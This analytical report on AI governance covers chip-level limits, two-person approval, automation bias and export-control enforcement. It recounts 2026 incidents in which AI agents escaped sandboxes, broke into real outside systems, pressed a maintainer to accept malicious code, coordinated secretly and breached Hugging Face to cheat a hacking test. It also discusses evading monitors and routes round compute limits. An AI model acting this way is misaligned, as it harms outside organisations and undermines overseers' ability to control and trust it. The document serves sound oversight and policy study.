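Many of the deployable mechanisms depend on cooperation from whoever owns the computers. For example, software can use power use, network traffic and processor activity to distinguish AI training from other work with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise what they are doing. Rival states could not assume cooperation, so a treaty between them would rely more on meters, off-switches and proofs of how a model was trained. Ansari found that these are among the least mature mechanisms.

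Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip limits, and that the new chips would take another 4 years to become widespread. That makes five and a half to eight years, so a programme started in April 2026 would finish between late 2031 and spring 2034. By then, more countries may be able to make advanced chips, which would make it harder for governments to get the limits into every advanced chip.

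The grades measure how close a mechanism is to use, not how well it resists attack. Export controls, for example, are deployable, but smugglers still evade them. The grades could also miss unpublished work inside chip companies.

Existing security features give some idea of how hard it is to protect a chip from whoever runs it. Intel designed a feature called SGX to keep part of a processor private even from the machine's owner, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to break into it. Nvidia's H100 has a secure mode for customers who share a data centre. According to research that Ansari cites, this mode does not protect the chip's operation from physical attack, and it did not yet cover jobs that run on several chips at once. Leading training runs use hundreds or thousands of chips, so it could not protect them.

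### Tamper-proof and tamper-evident chips

A tamper-proof chip would withstand any attempt to interfere with it. An attacker may succeed in tampering with a tamper-evident chip, but the attack leaves traces that an inspector can find later. Ansari argues that the standard a chip must meet depends on who is attacking it.

A company trying to avoid a licence fee or a reporting rule will mostly attack the software, for example by altering the firmware or disguising a training run as something else. Signed firmware and start-up checks can in principle block firmware changes, and the protection only has to make cheating more expensive than complying.

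A well-funded criminal or terrorist group, based in a country that tolerates it, might use commercially available equipment to work out a chip's secrets from its power use or to interfere with the circuit that checks a licence. Ansari doubts that Petrie's small licence blocks have enough room for defences against such attacks.

A state's laboratories could even edit a chip's circuits, but they would have to do it one chip at a time. The cost of defeating n chips is

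C = F + nv

where F is the cost of developing the attack and v is the cost of applying it to each chip. Suppose development costs $5 million. If the attack is a software change, v is close to zero, and defeating 10,000 chips costs little more than defeating one. If each chip needs $20,000 of laboratory work, the total is $205 million. A state would therefore do better to corrupt the designer or the factory, which could put the same hidden flaw into every chip. An intact seal would reveal nothing, because the flaw was there before anyone fitted the seal.

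Ansari's model for dealing with states is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors try to detect the diversion of nuclear material but can't physically prevent it. Tamper evidence works the same way, if somebody can examine the chips and the state fears exposure. A terrorist group won't admit inspectors, so its chips would have to resist attack without them. After a 2024 workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers, O'Gara and colleagues concluded that the protection might have to withstand states as well, and that engineers still needed to find out how to achieve this.

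### Routes round a chip limit

An owner may not need to attack the chip, because better algorithms let developers train an equally good model with less compute each year. If the compute needed halved every year, a rate chosen only for illustration, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 2 × 10²⁴ after five and a half years and 4 × 10²³ after eight, the two ends of Ansari's timetable. A cap set today would be far too high by the time most chips could enforce it. Regulators could keep lowering the cap, but according to research Ansari cites, a cap low enough to catch small dangerous models would disrupt many harmless academic and business projects.

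Developers can also build on models that already exist. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for the original training. In distillation, a developer trains a large "teacher" model and uses it to train a smaller one with similar abilities. A rule that counts only the smaller model's training would miss most of the compute. A meter on every chip would also count the teacher's training, if the regulator could link the two runs.

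A developer could also spread training over many sites. Ansari cites research showing that large-scale training can work with about a hundredth of the usual communication between computers. The computers training one model, INTELLECT-1, exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. At that interval, the proposed cap of 1 gigabyte a second between groups of chips would hardly slow the training of a model with 10 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, sending a full copy would take 20 seconds, or less than 1% of the 38 minutes. A model with a trillion weights would take 33 minutes to send, which could nearly double the training time unless the developer compressed the data or sent it less often. The cap would therefore still hinder the training of the largest models, and Ansari says it is unclear whether low-communication training can keep up with the leading developers.

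Splitting a job between cloud companies can hide it as well. BLOOM, an openly released language model, took 5.8 × 10²³ operations to train. Ansari describes an analysis showing that a developer could in theory have presented the training as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations each. The cloud companies would have to share information to notice the pattern.

Some owners could buy chips from another maker. The assessments Ansari reviewed disagree about how soon this will be a serious problem. One puts China's chip manufacturing generations behind in important areas, while another finds that Chinese chips are approaching the performance of recent Western designs. Ansari also cites a game-theory model in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up a rival's own chip industry. Compulsory limits inside exported chips might have the same effect.

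Developers who use older chips, weaker chips or slow connections need more time or money. This matters most to a company racing to build the largest model, and much less to somebody who is content with a smaller model or willing to wait.

### Thieves and insiders

In the best-known leak of model weights, somebody posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model on a public forum in March 2023, about a week after Meta announced that it would share them with approved researchers. The leak did not require a break-in, and a lock on Meta's own servers would not have prevented it, because copies had already left the company.

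There is less public information about attacks on model weights that companies keep private. In April 2026 OpenAI announced that attackers had compromised Axios, a widely used software library. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Identifies Security Issue Involving Third-Party Tool Axios* (2026), OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data or compromised its intellectual property. It still updated the certificates that show its Mac applications are genuine, in case someone tried to distribute a fake one. As far as OpenAI could tell, the incident was not an attack on the weights, but it threatened a signing process, and attestation and chip licences also depend on signing.

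A lack of reported thefts is weak evidence that the locks work, since victims may keep quiet or never find out. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes break-ins by its models at three outside organisations, and the two that Anthropic had contacted had not noticed them. Neither Anthropic's account nor OpenAI's public summary of its own incident that summer describes an employee trying to get past a two-person lock, so they provide no evidence about how well one would hold.

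The closest thing to a test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents moved through the company's research systems much as a human intruder might and eventually gained administrator access to a research cluster, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They had been exploiting internal systems for at least eleven days when a security alert on 19 July led to their discovery. OpenAI does not report that they copied any weights, and it says it is tightening access to weights. Eleven days would have been long enough for a thief to copy a terabyte, even under a cap on outgoing data that made the copying take nine days.

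### Agents that met no working barrier

In some of the 2026 incidents, agents reached the internet because nothing blocked them. *Incident Report*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated networks, using seven models. AISI had left internet access open so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against dangerous hacking. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it.

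Seventeen of the actions came from Claude Mythos 5 and two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. This implies that Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%, compared with one of 35 for Sol. These are poor estimates of how often the models would misbehave elsewhere, because the runs affected one another. One agent left accounts and instructions that later agents used. AISI had also set up some tasks incorrectly, so the agent believed it had to go beyond the task to succeed. But some agents misbehaved even with the right instructions.

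The maintainer refused the malicious code. On 28 July AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual outgoing data, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The activity had started on 25 July. A separate barrier around AISI's other systems held, but no agent tried to break it, so the incident provides little evidence of its strength.

Anthropic's test environment was supposed to have no internet access, and Anthropic told Claude that it had none, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the tests, had left a connection open. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found that Claude had broken into real systems in six of them, the earliest in April.

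The six runs involved three models. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 concluded that its target was real and carried on, reaching a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, until the website hosting it removed it automatically. An unreleased research model stopped on its own when it worked out that the system it had entered was real. So a model's training can act as a limit, though here it did so only after the break-in. Anthropic says that more advanced models may respond better, but that three incidents are too few to establish this.

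OpenAI later made a similar mistake, even though it had spent part of the summer improving its defences. It had paused some training for two weeks (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026), citing the July incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Then, in September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). OpenAI said it contained the incident, but the published accounts don't explain how.

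This time OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October. During the pause it had teams of agents attack its defences, and they found ways to leave their sandboxes and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses before it resumed training. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, it said it had found no route that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. That is reassuring about the monitors, but the escapes mean that the isolation was still weak after the August improvements.

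### The limits that failed in the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents defeated a working barrier in July. The company had tested the sandboxes and cut them off from the open internet, but let them use a shared internal service for installing software. The agents escaped through that service by combining several previously unknown flaws. An investigation by METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately shared information on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). An unreleased model was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%. Forlini reports that the agents also got into four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

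The agents were trying to cheat on a test of hacking skill. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been answered correctly by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but they attacked Hugging Face partly because they wrongly believed that the scoring software would reject an answer obtained by cheating. They gained nothing from the break-in. A system designer who assumed that agents would attack only when it benefited them would not have anticipated this attack.

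OpenAI tested these models without the safeguards it puts around its public products and without the software that monitors agents' written reasoning. In a later experiment, the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT made agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. Both findings are the company's own and concern an attack it had already studied.

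Even a hundredfold reduction might not be enough on its own. If it applied equally to the 700 agents that joined the attack, about seven would still have joined, and they could have passed on what they found. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from transferring private data, but they could not protect Hugging Face while other agents were willing to continue, much as in the unilateralist's curse.

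Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings before the breach. An OpenAI team saw an agent use the message board and noticed unauthorised internet access in late May. In early July the agents overloaded the shared service and caused an outage. Security staff closed one known route and rebuilt the service, but those in charge did not understand what the agents had been doing, and testing resumed. By 8 July the agents were online again.

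Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI began stopping the test runs, and the next day it linked them to the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked for credentials to be revoked and found they already had been. Hugging Face had therefore started to limit the damage before OpenAI, which was running the agents, knew about it.

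### When the owner decides whether to check

All these organisations wanted to keep their agents away from outside systems, or at least did not want them to attack anyone. A company head who wanted to let a model out could do so without finding a software flaw, by ordering someone to open a connection like the one Anthropic left open by accident, or to switch off a filter, as AISI did on purpose. Without a law behind the limit, such an order might break only the company's own policy.

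Outsiders may also struggle to find out whether a limit has failed. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI took weeks to disclose an earlier incident in which its agents took over the site to exchange messages. OpenAI did invite outside investigators after the Hugging Face breach. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people worked at the company's offices over a total of six days, with access to about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity. METR took no payment.

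But OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). Agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The agreement also excluded the question of whether the safeguards worked. The investigators could therefore explain in detail why the agents attacked, but they could not tell whether OpenAI's repairs would stop another attempt.

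The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and have independent researchers investigate, or at least review, the worst ones. A company can agree to this voluntarily, as OpenAI partly did, but it can then choose which incidents to include and when the investigation ends. A legal duty could take those choices away. Such a duty would not have revealed the unknown software flaws in OpenAI's systems, and a government body can also misjudge an agent, as AISI did. But a law could have required somebody to act on the warnings from May.

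Law could also give outsiders the right to test fixes. In October, METR and Redwood disclosed that they had found several further weaknesses at OpenAI during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the groups had not verified the fixes.

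## Does a second approver catch what the first one misses?

A two-person lock is more useful when the second person decides independently. A security officer who reads the request and checks the reason for it before deciding is a real obstacle, but a colleague who signs because somebody senior already has adds little more than a delay.

### The arithmetic of shared approval

Suppose each approver wrongly passes 10% of harmful requests and wrongly refuses 5% of good ones. If both of two approvers must agree, and they err independently, a harmful request gets through only when both make the mistake:

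0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%.

But both approvers must now approve a good request, so the pair blocks 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of good requests, nearly twice the 5% that one approver would block.

Requiring three approvals out of five reduces both errors. A harmful request then passes only if at least three people wrongly approve it. There are ten ways to pick which three of the five err, each with a probability of 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.00081, which makes 0.81% in all. Including the cases in which four or five people err brings the total to about 0.86%. A good request is blocked only if at least three people wrongly refuse it, and by the same calculation, the probability is about 0.12%.

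| Rule | Harmful requests passed | Good requests blocked | People who read each request |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 10% | 5% | 1 |
| Two of two, judging independently | 1% | 9.75% | 2 |
| Three of five, judging independently | 0.86% | 0.12% | 5 |
| Two of two, where the second approves 93% of whatever the first passed | 9.3% | 11.65% | 2 |

If a company handles 200 requests a day and each takes five minutes to read, two reviewers spend about 33 hours a day on them in total, and five spend about 83. The company could ask reviewers one at a time and stop once three agree, which would take about 53 hours if nearly all the requests were good. But each request would then take longer, and later reviewers might learn how earlier ones had voted. Using five reviewers instead of two lowers the share of harmful requests that get through only from 1% to 0.86%, and most of the benefit is in fewer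 wrong refusals.

In the table's last row, the second approver hardly checks the requests. This pair stops only seven more harmful requests in every thousand than a single approver does, and it blocks more than twice as many good ones. The company could still truthfully claim to have two-person control.

Errors can also overlap when everybody is paying attention. Suppose 5% of harmful requests are disguised well enough to fool anyone, and approvers err independently on the rest, so that each still misses 10% overall. Requiring approval from both of two approvers then lets through about 5.3% of harmful requests, and requiring it from any three of five lets through about 5.1%. Adding more approvers with the same information could not get that below 5%.

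### Corruption games with two officials

Auditors and anti-corruption bodies call shared approval the four-eyes principle. In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, Schikora (2011) found that organisations such as the OECD and Transparency International recommended it on little evidence, and tested it on 192 people at the University of Munich.

One participant, playing a firm, could offer an official a bribe of up to 12 units, which the experimenter tripled. The official could reject the bribe, or accept it and then decide whether to deliver the favour. Delivering it gave the firm 16 units, cost the official 4 and took 24 from outsiders, either other participants or the charity Doctors without Borders. The same people played together for ten rounds.

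In some sessions two officials had to decide together. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and decided again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they still couldn't agree, the honest choice took effect, so either official could veto a corrupt deal.

With one official, 25% of possible deals succeeded. With two, 47% succeeded when each official received the full bribe, and 42% when they had to split it. If each had behaved like a lone official, independently of the other, about 6% would have succeeded (0.25 × 0.25).

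Schikora's explanation draws partly on the messages, in which arguments about profit dominated and crowded out concern for the people who would lose. Pairs also seemed better at working out that returning a favour kept the bribes coming. They were much more likely than single officials to deliver in return for a large bribe, but no more likely for a small one.

Both officials in this game earned money by approving, and they could talk before the decision became final. A security officer who gains nothing from a request would not have the same incentive to approve it. The stakes were also small, with participants earning about €14 on average. The game is most relevant to approvers who share a bonus or report to the same boss.

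Other experiments had different results. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, put the second person on the side that pays the bribe. This made no difference when people played once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. Horten, in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four Eyes Principle*, counts two experiments in which the principle increased corruption and one in which it decreased. These results make it unsafe to estimate the chance that both approvers fail by multiplying their error rates when the two can talk and profit together, but the studies are too few to show that shared approval usually backfires.

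### Automation bias and laws that require human oversight

Approvers who don't want to collude may still trust a machine too much, which psychologists call automation bias. They may overlook a problem because the system gave no warning, or follow its advice when other evidence contradicts it.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 laws, bills and official documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions that an algorithm makes on its own, and an official's brief glance at the result may be enough to comply. Others leave the final decision to the official's discretion. The strictest call for "meaningful" oversight by someone who can overrule the algorithm, understands it and weighs other evidence, but none of them defines "meaningful".

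Green concludes that most research supports none of these approaches. In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges make the opposite mistake with software that predicts whether a defendant is safe to release. They often overrule it to keep people in jail, and they tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

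In the studies Green cites, automation bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to check the system. Explaining an algorithm's output sometimes made people trust it more even when it was wrong. But staff who used a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overruled many of its errors.

Green also argues that these laws do harm by making faulty systems look safe. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the official using the system instead of the managers who chose it. Green would instead require an agency to prove that its form of oversight works, publish the evidence and win public approval before using the algorithm.

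Most of this research concerns a person judging a prediction about somebody else, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Some requests to use an AI system are easier to check. For example, a second approver can look up whether a supplier's account number is on a list. Deciding whether an executive has a good reason to open a model without safeguards is more like the judges' task.

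If nearly all requests are good, a careful approver will agree to nearly all of them. Frequent agreement therefore doesn't prove rubber-stamping, though some of the guidance in Green's review treats it as proof, and pressure to refuse more requests would mostly block good ones. A regulator would do better to measure whether approvers catch bad requests, by occasionally sending them a fake bad request.

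### Approval fatigue among users of coding agents

In 2026 Anthropic ran a large-scale test of this kind. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, gives a figure of 97%.

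Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew somebody was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no real effect. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it.

Testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, when a person's approval offered little protection.

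These figures come from a company that was replacing human approval with its own AI check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were also working on other people's code and might have been more careful with their own. But Anthropic's data on ordinary use suggest that many users are tired of approving as well. By June 2026, almost half of active users of its command-line version had created rules that let some commands run without asking, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

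Approval requests can weaken the limit they are meant to enforce, because users who receive too many look for a way to turn them off. Engineers could do the same with a two-key lock on model weights if they needed the second key fifty times a day.

The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them for a whole task, compared with 3% of requests to run a single command. The gap suggests that they read a plan more closely than one more command after dozens of others. It doesn't measure how well they spot danger, since people may reject a plan because they want something else done.

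### Two people and a facial-recognition match

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act adds an oversight requirement for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by matching faces on camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it, according to the text reprinted by the German data-protection firm DATUREX.

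Suppose a stadium's cameras match a visitor to a list of banned fans. Before staff turn the visitor away, two trained people must each compare the images and confirm the match. If one countersigns the other's decision without comparing the images, the second check is hardly separate. Two AI systems would not satisfy the rule either, because it requires natural persons.

Recital 73 of the Act, an explanatory passage, makes the rule easier to meet. According to the text reproduced by DATUREX, the two people may work for the same organisation, and one may be the system's operator. It may be enough for the system to log both checks automatically. But a log can show that two people clicked a button without showing whether the second looked at the face or only at the first person's answer.

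There is also a large exception for police, migration, border and asylum work where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. A wrong match in these settings can lead to an arrest or a deportation. Green mentions a man whom Detroit police arrested solely because of a match that was clearly wrong. A second, separate check might have prevented an arrest like that, but a European country could exempt its police from the requirement.

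The rule won't apply to this class of systems until 2 December 2027, under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July. Systems already in use by then have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must take the necessary steps to comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design doesn't change.

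So nobody can yet observe how the duty affects the number of false matches people act on. The London finding is a reason for caution, because two officers who both overrate the software are likely to confirm many of the same mistakes. Even once the duty applies, inspectors will find it hard to assess how well people carry it out. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there is still no clear standard for judging whether oversight is effective, or whether an overseer has recognised their own automation bias.

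### What makes a second approval worth having

The second approver needs information that did not come from the person making the request. Suppose the head of a company asks to open a model without safeguards and writes that the security team needs it for a test. If both approvers read only that note, a false reason will fool both. An approver who phones the security team can find out that no test is planned. It also helps if neither approver sees the other's answer before giving their own. Schikora's officials saw each other's answers and then discussed them.

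When the second approver works for a different employer, it is harder for one boss to put pressure on both approvers. Some outside approvers, such as a lender that must approve a borrower's large payments, also have their own money at risk. But an outsider knows less about the business, so it will probably refuse more good requests or take longer to decide.

Approvers also need enough time to read each request. At five minutes each, 100 requests take more than eight hours. An approver who has only one hour can spend 36 seconds on each. A company can hire more approvers or, more cheaply, ask for approval only before critical or irreversible acts, as Singapore's framework suggests.

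Finally, a wrong approval should cost the approver something. Say an approver loses L by approving a harmful request and D by refusing a good one, and thinks the request has a probability h of being harmful. Approving is the better choice for that person only if

hL < (1 − h)D.

If L is zero, the approver's best choice is to approve everything that might be good. A junior employee is in roughly this position if their boss dislikes refusals and nobody will blame them for a disaster. If L is 99 times D, the best choice is to refuse whenever h is above 1%. A law could raise L by holding approvers responsible for what they sign, and lower D by protecting them from dismissal when they refuse.

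Raising L too far would make approvers refuse almost anything unusual. It would also be unfair to punish people for missing what they had no way to see, as Green argues about officials who are blamed for bad software. Approvers should be held responsible for checks they could have made and didn't. Somebody also has to be held responsible for giving them only an hour to review 100 requests.

### AI systems as second approvers

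An AI system can check every request without getting tired. Anthropic launched its AI check, called auto mode, on 24 March 2026, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and began making it the default in August. A separate Claude model, called a classifier, examines risky actions before they run. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study with the testers and did no worse in long sessions.

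In the version Anthropic described around the launch, the classifier sees what the user asked for and what the agent is about to do. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. It also hides the web pages and files the agent has read, because these might contain an attacker's instructions. This makes the classifier more independent of the agent than a colleague who has just heard the agent's case, but leaves it with less information. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it.

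Auto mode judges risky actions in two stages. A fast filter flags actions, and the classifier then reasons through each flagged action before deciding whether to block it. On real traffic inside Anthropic, the filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second stage cut this to 0.4%. But in a set of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, it raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. Adding the second stage makes the system more permissive because an action goes through if either stage passes it. Both stages also use the same model and the same information, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

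Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. A human approver can make the same mistake by not checking what a boss's earlier approval was meant to cover.

In the study with the testers, the AI check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked six that the AI check had allowed. The published totals imply that both missed 110 of the 1,053 commands. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed about 100.

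| Approval needed from | Dangerous commands passed, out of 1,053 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The tester only | 910 | 86.4% |
| The AI check only | 116 | 11.0% |
| Both | 110 | 10.4% |

The AI check therefore added a great deal to human approval but gained very little from it. Their overlapping errors explain only a little of this. The human testers caught so few dangerous commands that they would have added little even if their errors had been fully independent of the AI's.

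These figures compare an AI with people, and two AI systems may overlap more in what they miss. If an agent and its approver come from the same developer, they may have learned the same mistaken idea of what is safe, or have the same hidden loyalty. A model from another company would be a better second approver, although developers often train on similar data and may leave similar gaps. The approver must also have no way to communicate with the agents it checks, such as the message board that OpenAI's agents improvised.

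An AI approver, like other limits inside a company, is a weak restraint on a company head who can order staff to remove it. It also can't go to a regulator or a court, as a human colleague could, unless somebody has built a way for it to do so. Even an ordinary user of Claude Code can leave auto mode and run a blocked command by hand.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, despite its testers' 13.6% catch rate. In that test, the dangerous command came among many routine ones. If an AI check handles the routine requests, a person may have only a few to consider each day, and time to ask why someone wants them.

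## Do law and technical limits work better together?

No published study appears to have measured what a law and a technical limit achieve together at a company that trains the strongest AI models. The laws are new (California's SB 53 has applied only since January 2026), and most limits on AI chips still exist only as designs. Disasters, the outcomes that matter most, are also rare, so a company could go years without one whether its technical limits are strong or weak.

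An ideal study would compare similar companies with neither control, with the law alone, with the limit alone and with both. Suppose the law alone prevents a share a of forbidden acts and the limit alone prevents a share b. If they work independently, the two together prevent

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b).

If a law and a technical limit each prevented half of the acts they target, and their effects were independent, together they would prevent 75%. They would prevent less if the technical limit mostly stopped people whom the law had already deterred, and more if the law kept people from removing the limit.

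Other fields have paired laws with technical limits for longer, but none of the cases below has figures for all four groups. AI chip exports are the closest case, because Congress may soon add a technical check to a law that smugglers have evaded for years.

### Chip smuggling under paper controls

The US Commerce Department put export controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. So far it has enforced them mostly through paperwork and inspections. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that by the end of 2025 smugglers had moved chips into China with the combined computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s. The median estimate is 660,000 H100s, about a third of China's total AI compute.

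Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. It added up the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected smuggling gave a median of about 530,000. It also estimated sales on China's grey market by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one handled, which gave a median of about 700,000. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected, and Epoch AI allowed for anything from 10% to 80%.

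Other estimates are close. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, put the number for 2024 alone at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips (*New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National*, 2025). An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024 and Epoch AI borrowed much of its grey-market method.

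Counts from documents are far smaller. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, found Chinese universities and institutes buying at least 56 restricted chips in about six months, and 50 shipments worth $13.4 million that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. These are minimums because it counted only chips named in the documents. Customs records suggest that the totals may be much higher. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. Countries often record the same trade differently, but this gap is large.

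The controls made chips more expensive in China. In two cases that Epoch AI lists, smugglers resold $50 million of chips for $103 million and $180 million of chips for $230 million. But smuggling tripled, from about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. Epoch AI attributes part of the rise to new restrictions in April 2025. These made the rules stricter without adding a better way to check on the chips, and they seem to have led more buyers to turn to smugglers.

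The clearest example of the weakness of inspections is a case that has yet to be proved in court. The Justice Department alleges that three people conspired to divert servers containing AI chips to China. Epoch AI links the case to the server maker Supermicro and puts the purchases at $2.5 billion. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported that, according to prosecutors, the group shipped the real servers to China, then showed the manufacturer's compliance staff thousands of non-working "dummy" servers, using hair dryers to move labels from the real machines to the fakes. When Commerce officials planned a visit, the defendants allegedly prepared the dummies again, according to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*.

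### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's tracking rule

A bipartisan group of eight lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in the House on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The bill would have the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad, so that officials could check whether anyone had diverted them. The mechanism could be a signal from the chip, an inspection of the site, or a signed statement from the company.

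That choice decides whether the Act pairs law with a technical limit at all. Site visits alone would be more of the paper control that dummy servers allegedly defeated. Rehman, a critic who admits to having no legal experience, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 mentions "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random. An owner who knows the date of an audit can prepare for it. That version of the bill also gives Commerce up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

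The Act is close to becoming law. By November it was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cites people familiar with the talks, who said that in early December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker to approve its inclusion in the final bill. They also said the text had changed little. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

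In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, describes the reaction of Nvidia's own staff in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this." The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm Foster's account.

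The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the Act, writes that prototypes already run on H100 chips. It also describes the industry's position as circular, because trade associations wanted tracking validated "at a global deployment scale" before any law required it, but companies had little reason to deploy it at that scale without a law.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia then announced that it would itself require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits, and Nvidia says it already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that about 466,000 chips have already been smuggled into China.

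Nvidia made the announcement the day before its chief executive was due to face Congress, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The article cites a Bloomberg report that describes it as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls. The announcement is less of a reversal on kill switches, since software that reports a location doesn't turn anything off.

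For now, this technical check has little legal backing. Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what happens to a customer who ignores it, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia could also drop the requirement once Congress loses interest. The Act could make it permanent and extend it to other chip makers if Commerce chose tracking over audits.

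### What tracking can show and what it cannot stop

A dummy server can carry a real label, but it can't sign a random number with a real chip's private key. Suppose a third of a customer's chips are missing, and an inspector picks ten serial numbers at random and asks each chip to answer. The probability that at least one fails is

1 − (2/3)¹⁰ ≈ 98%.

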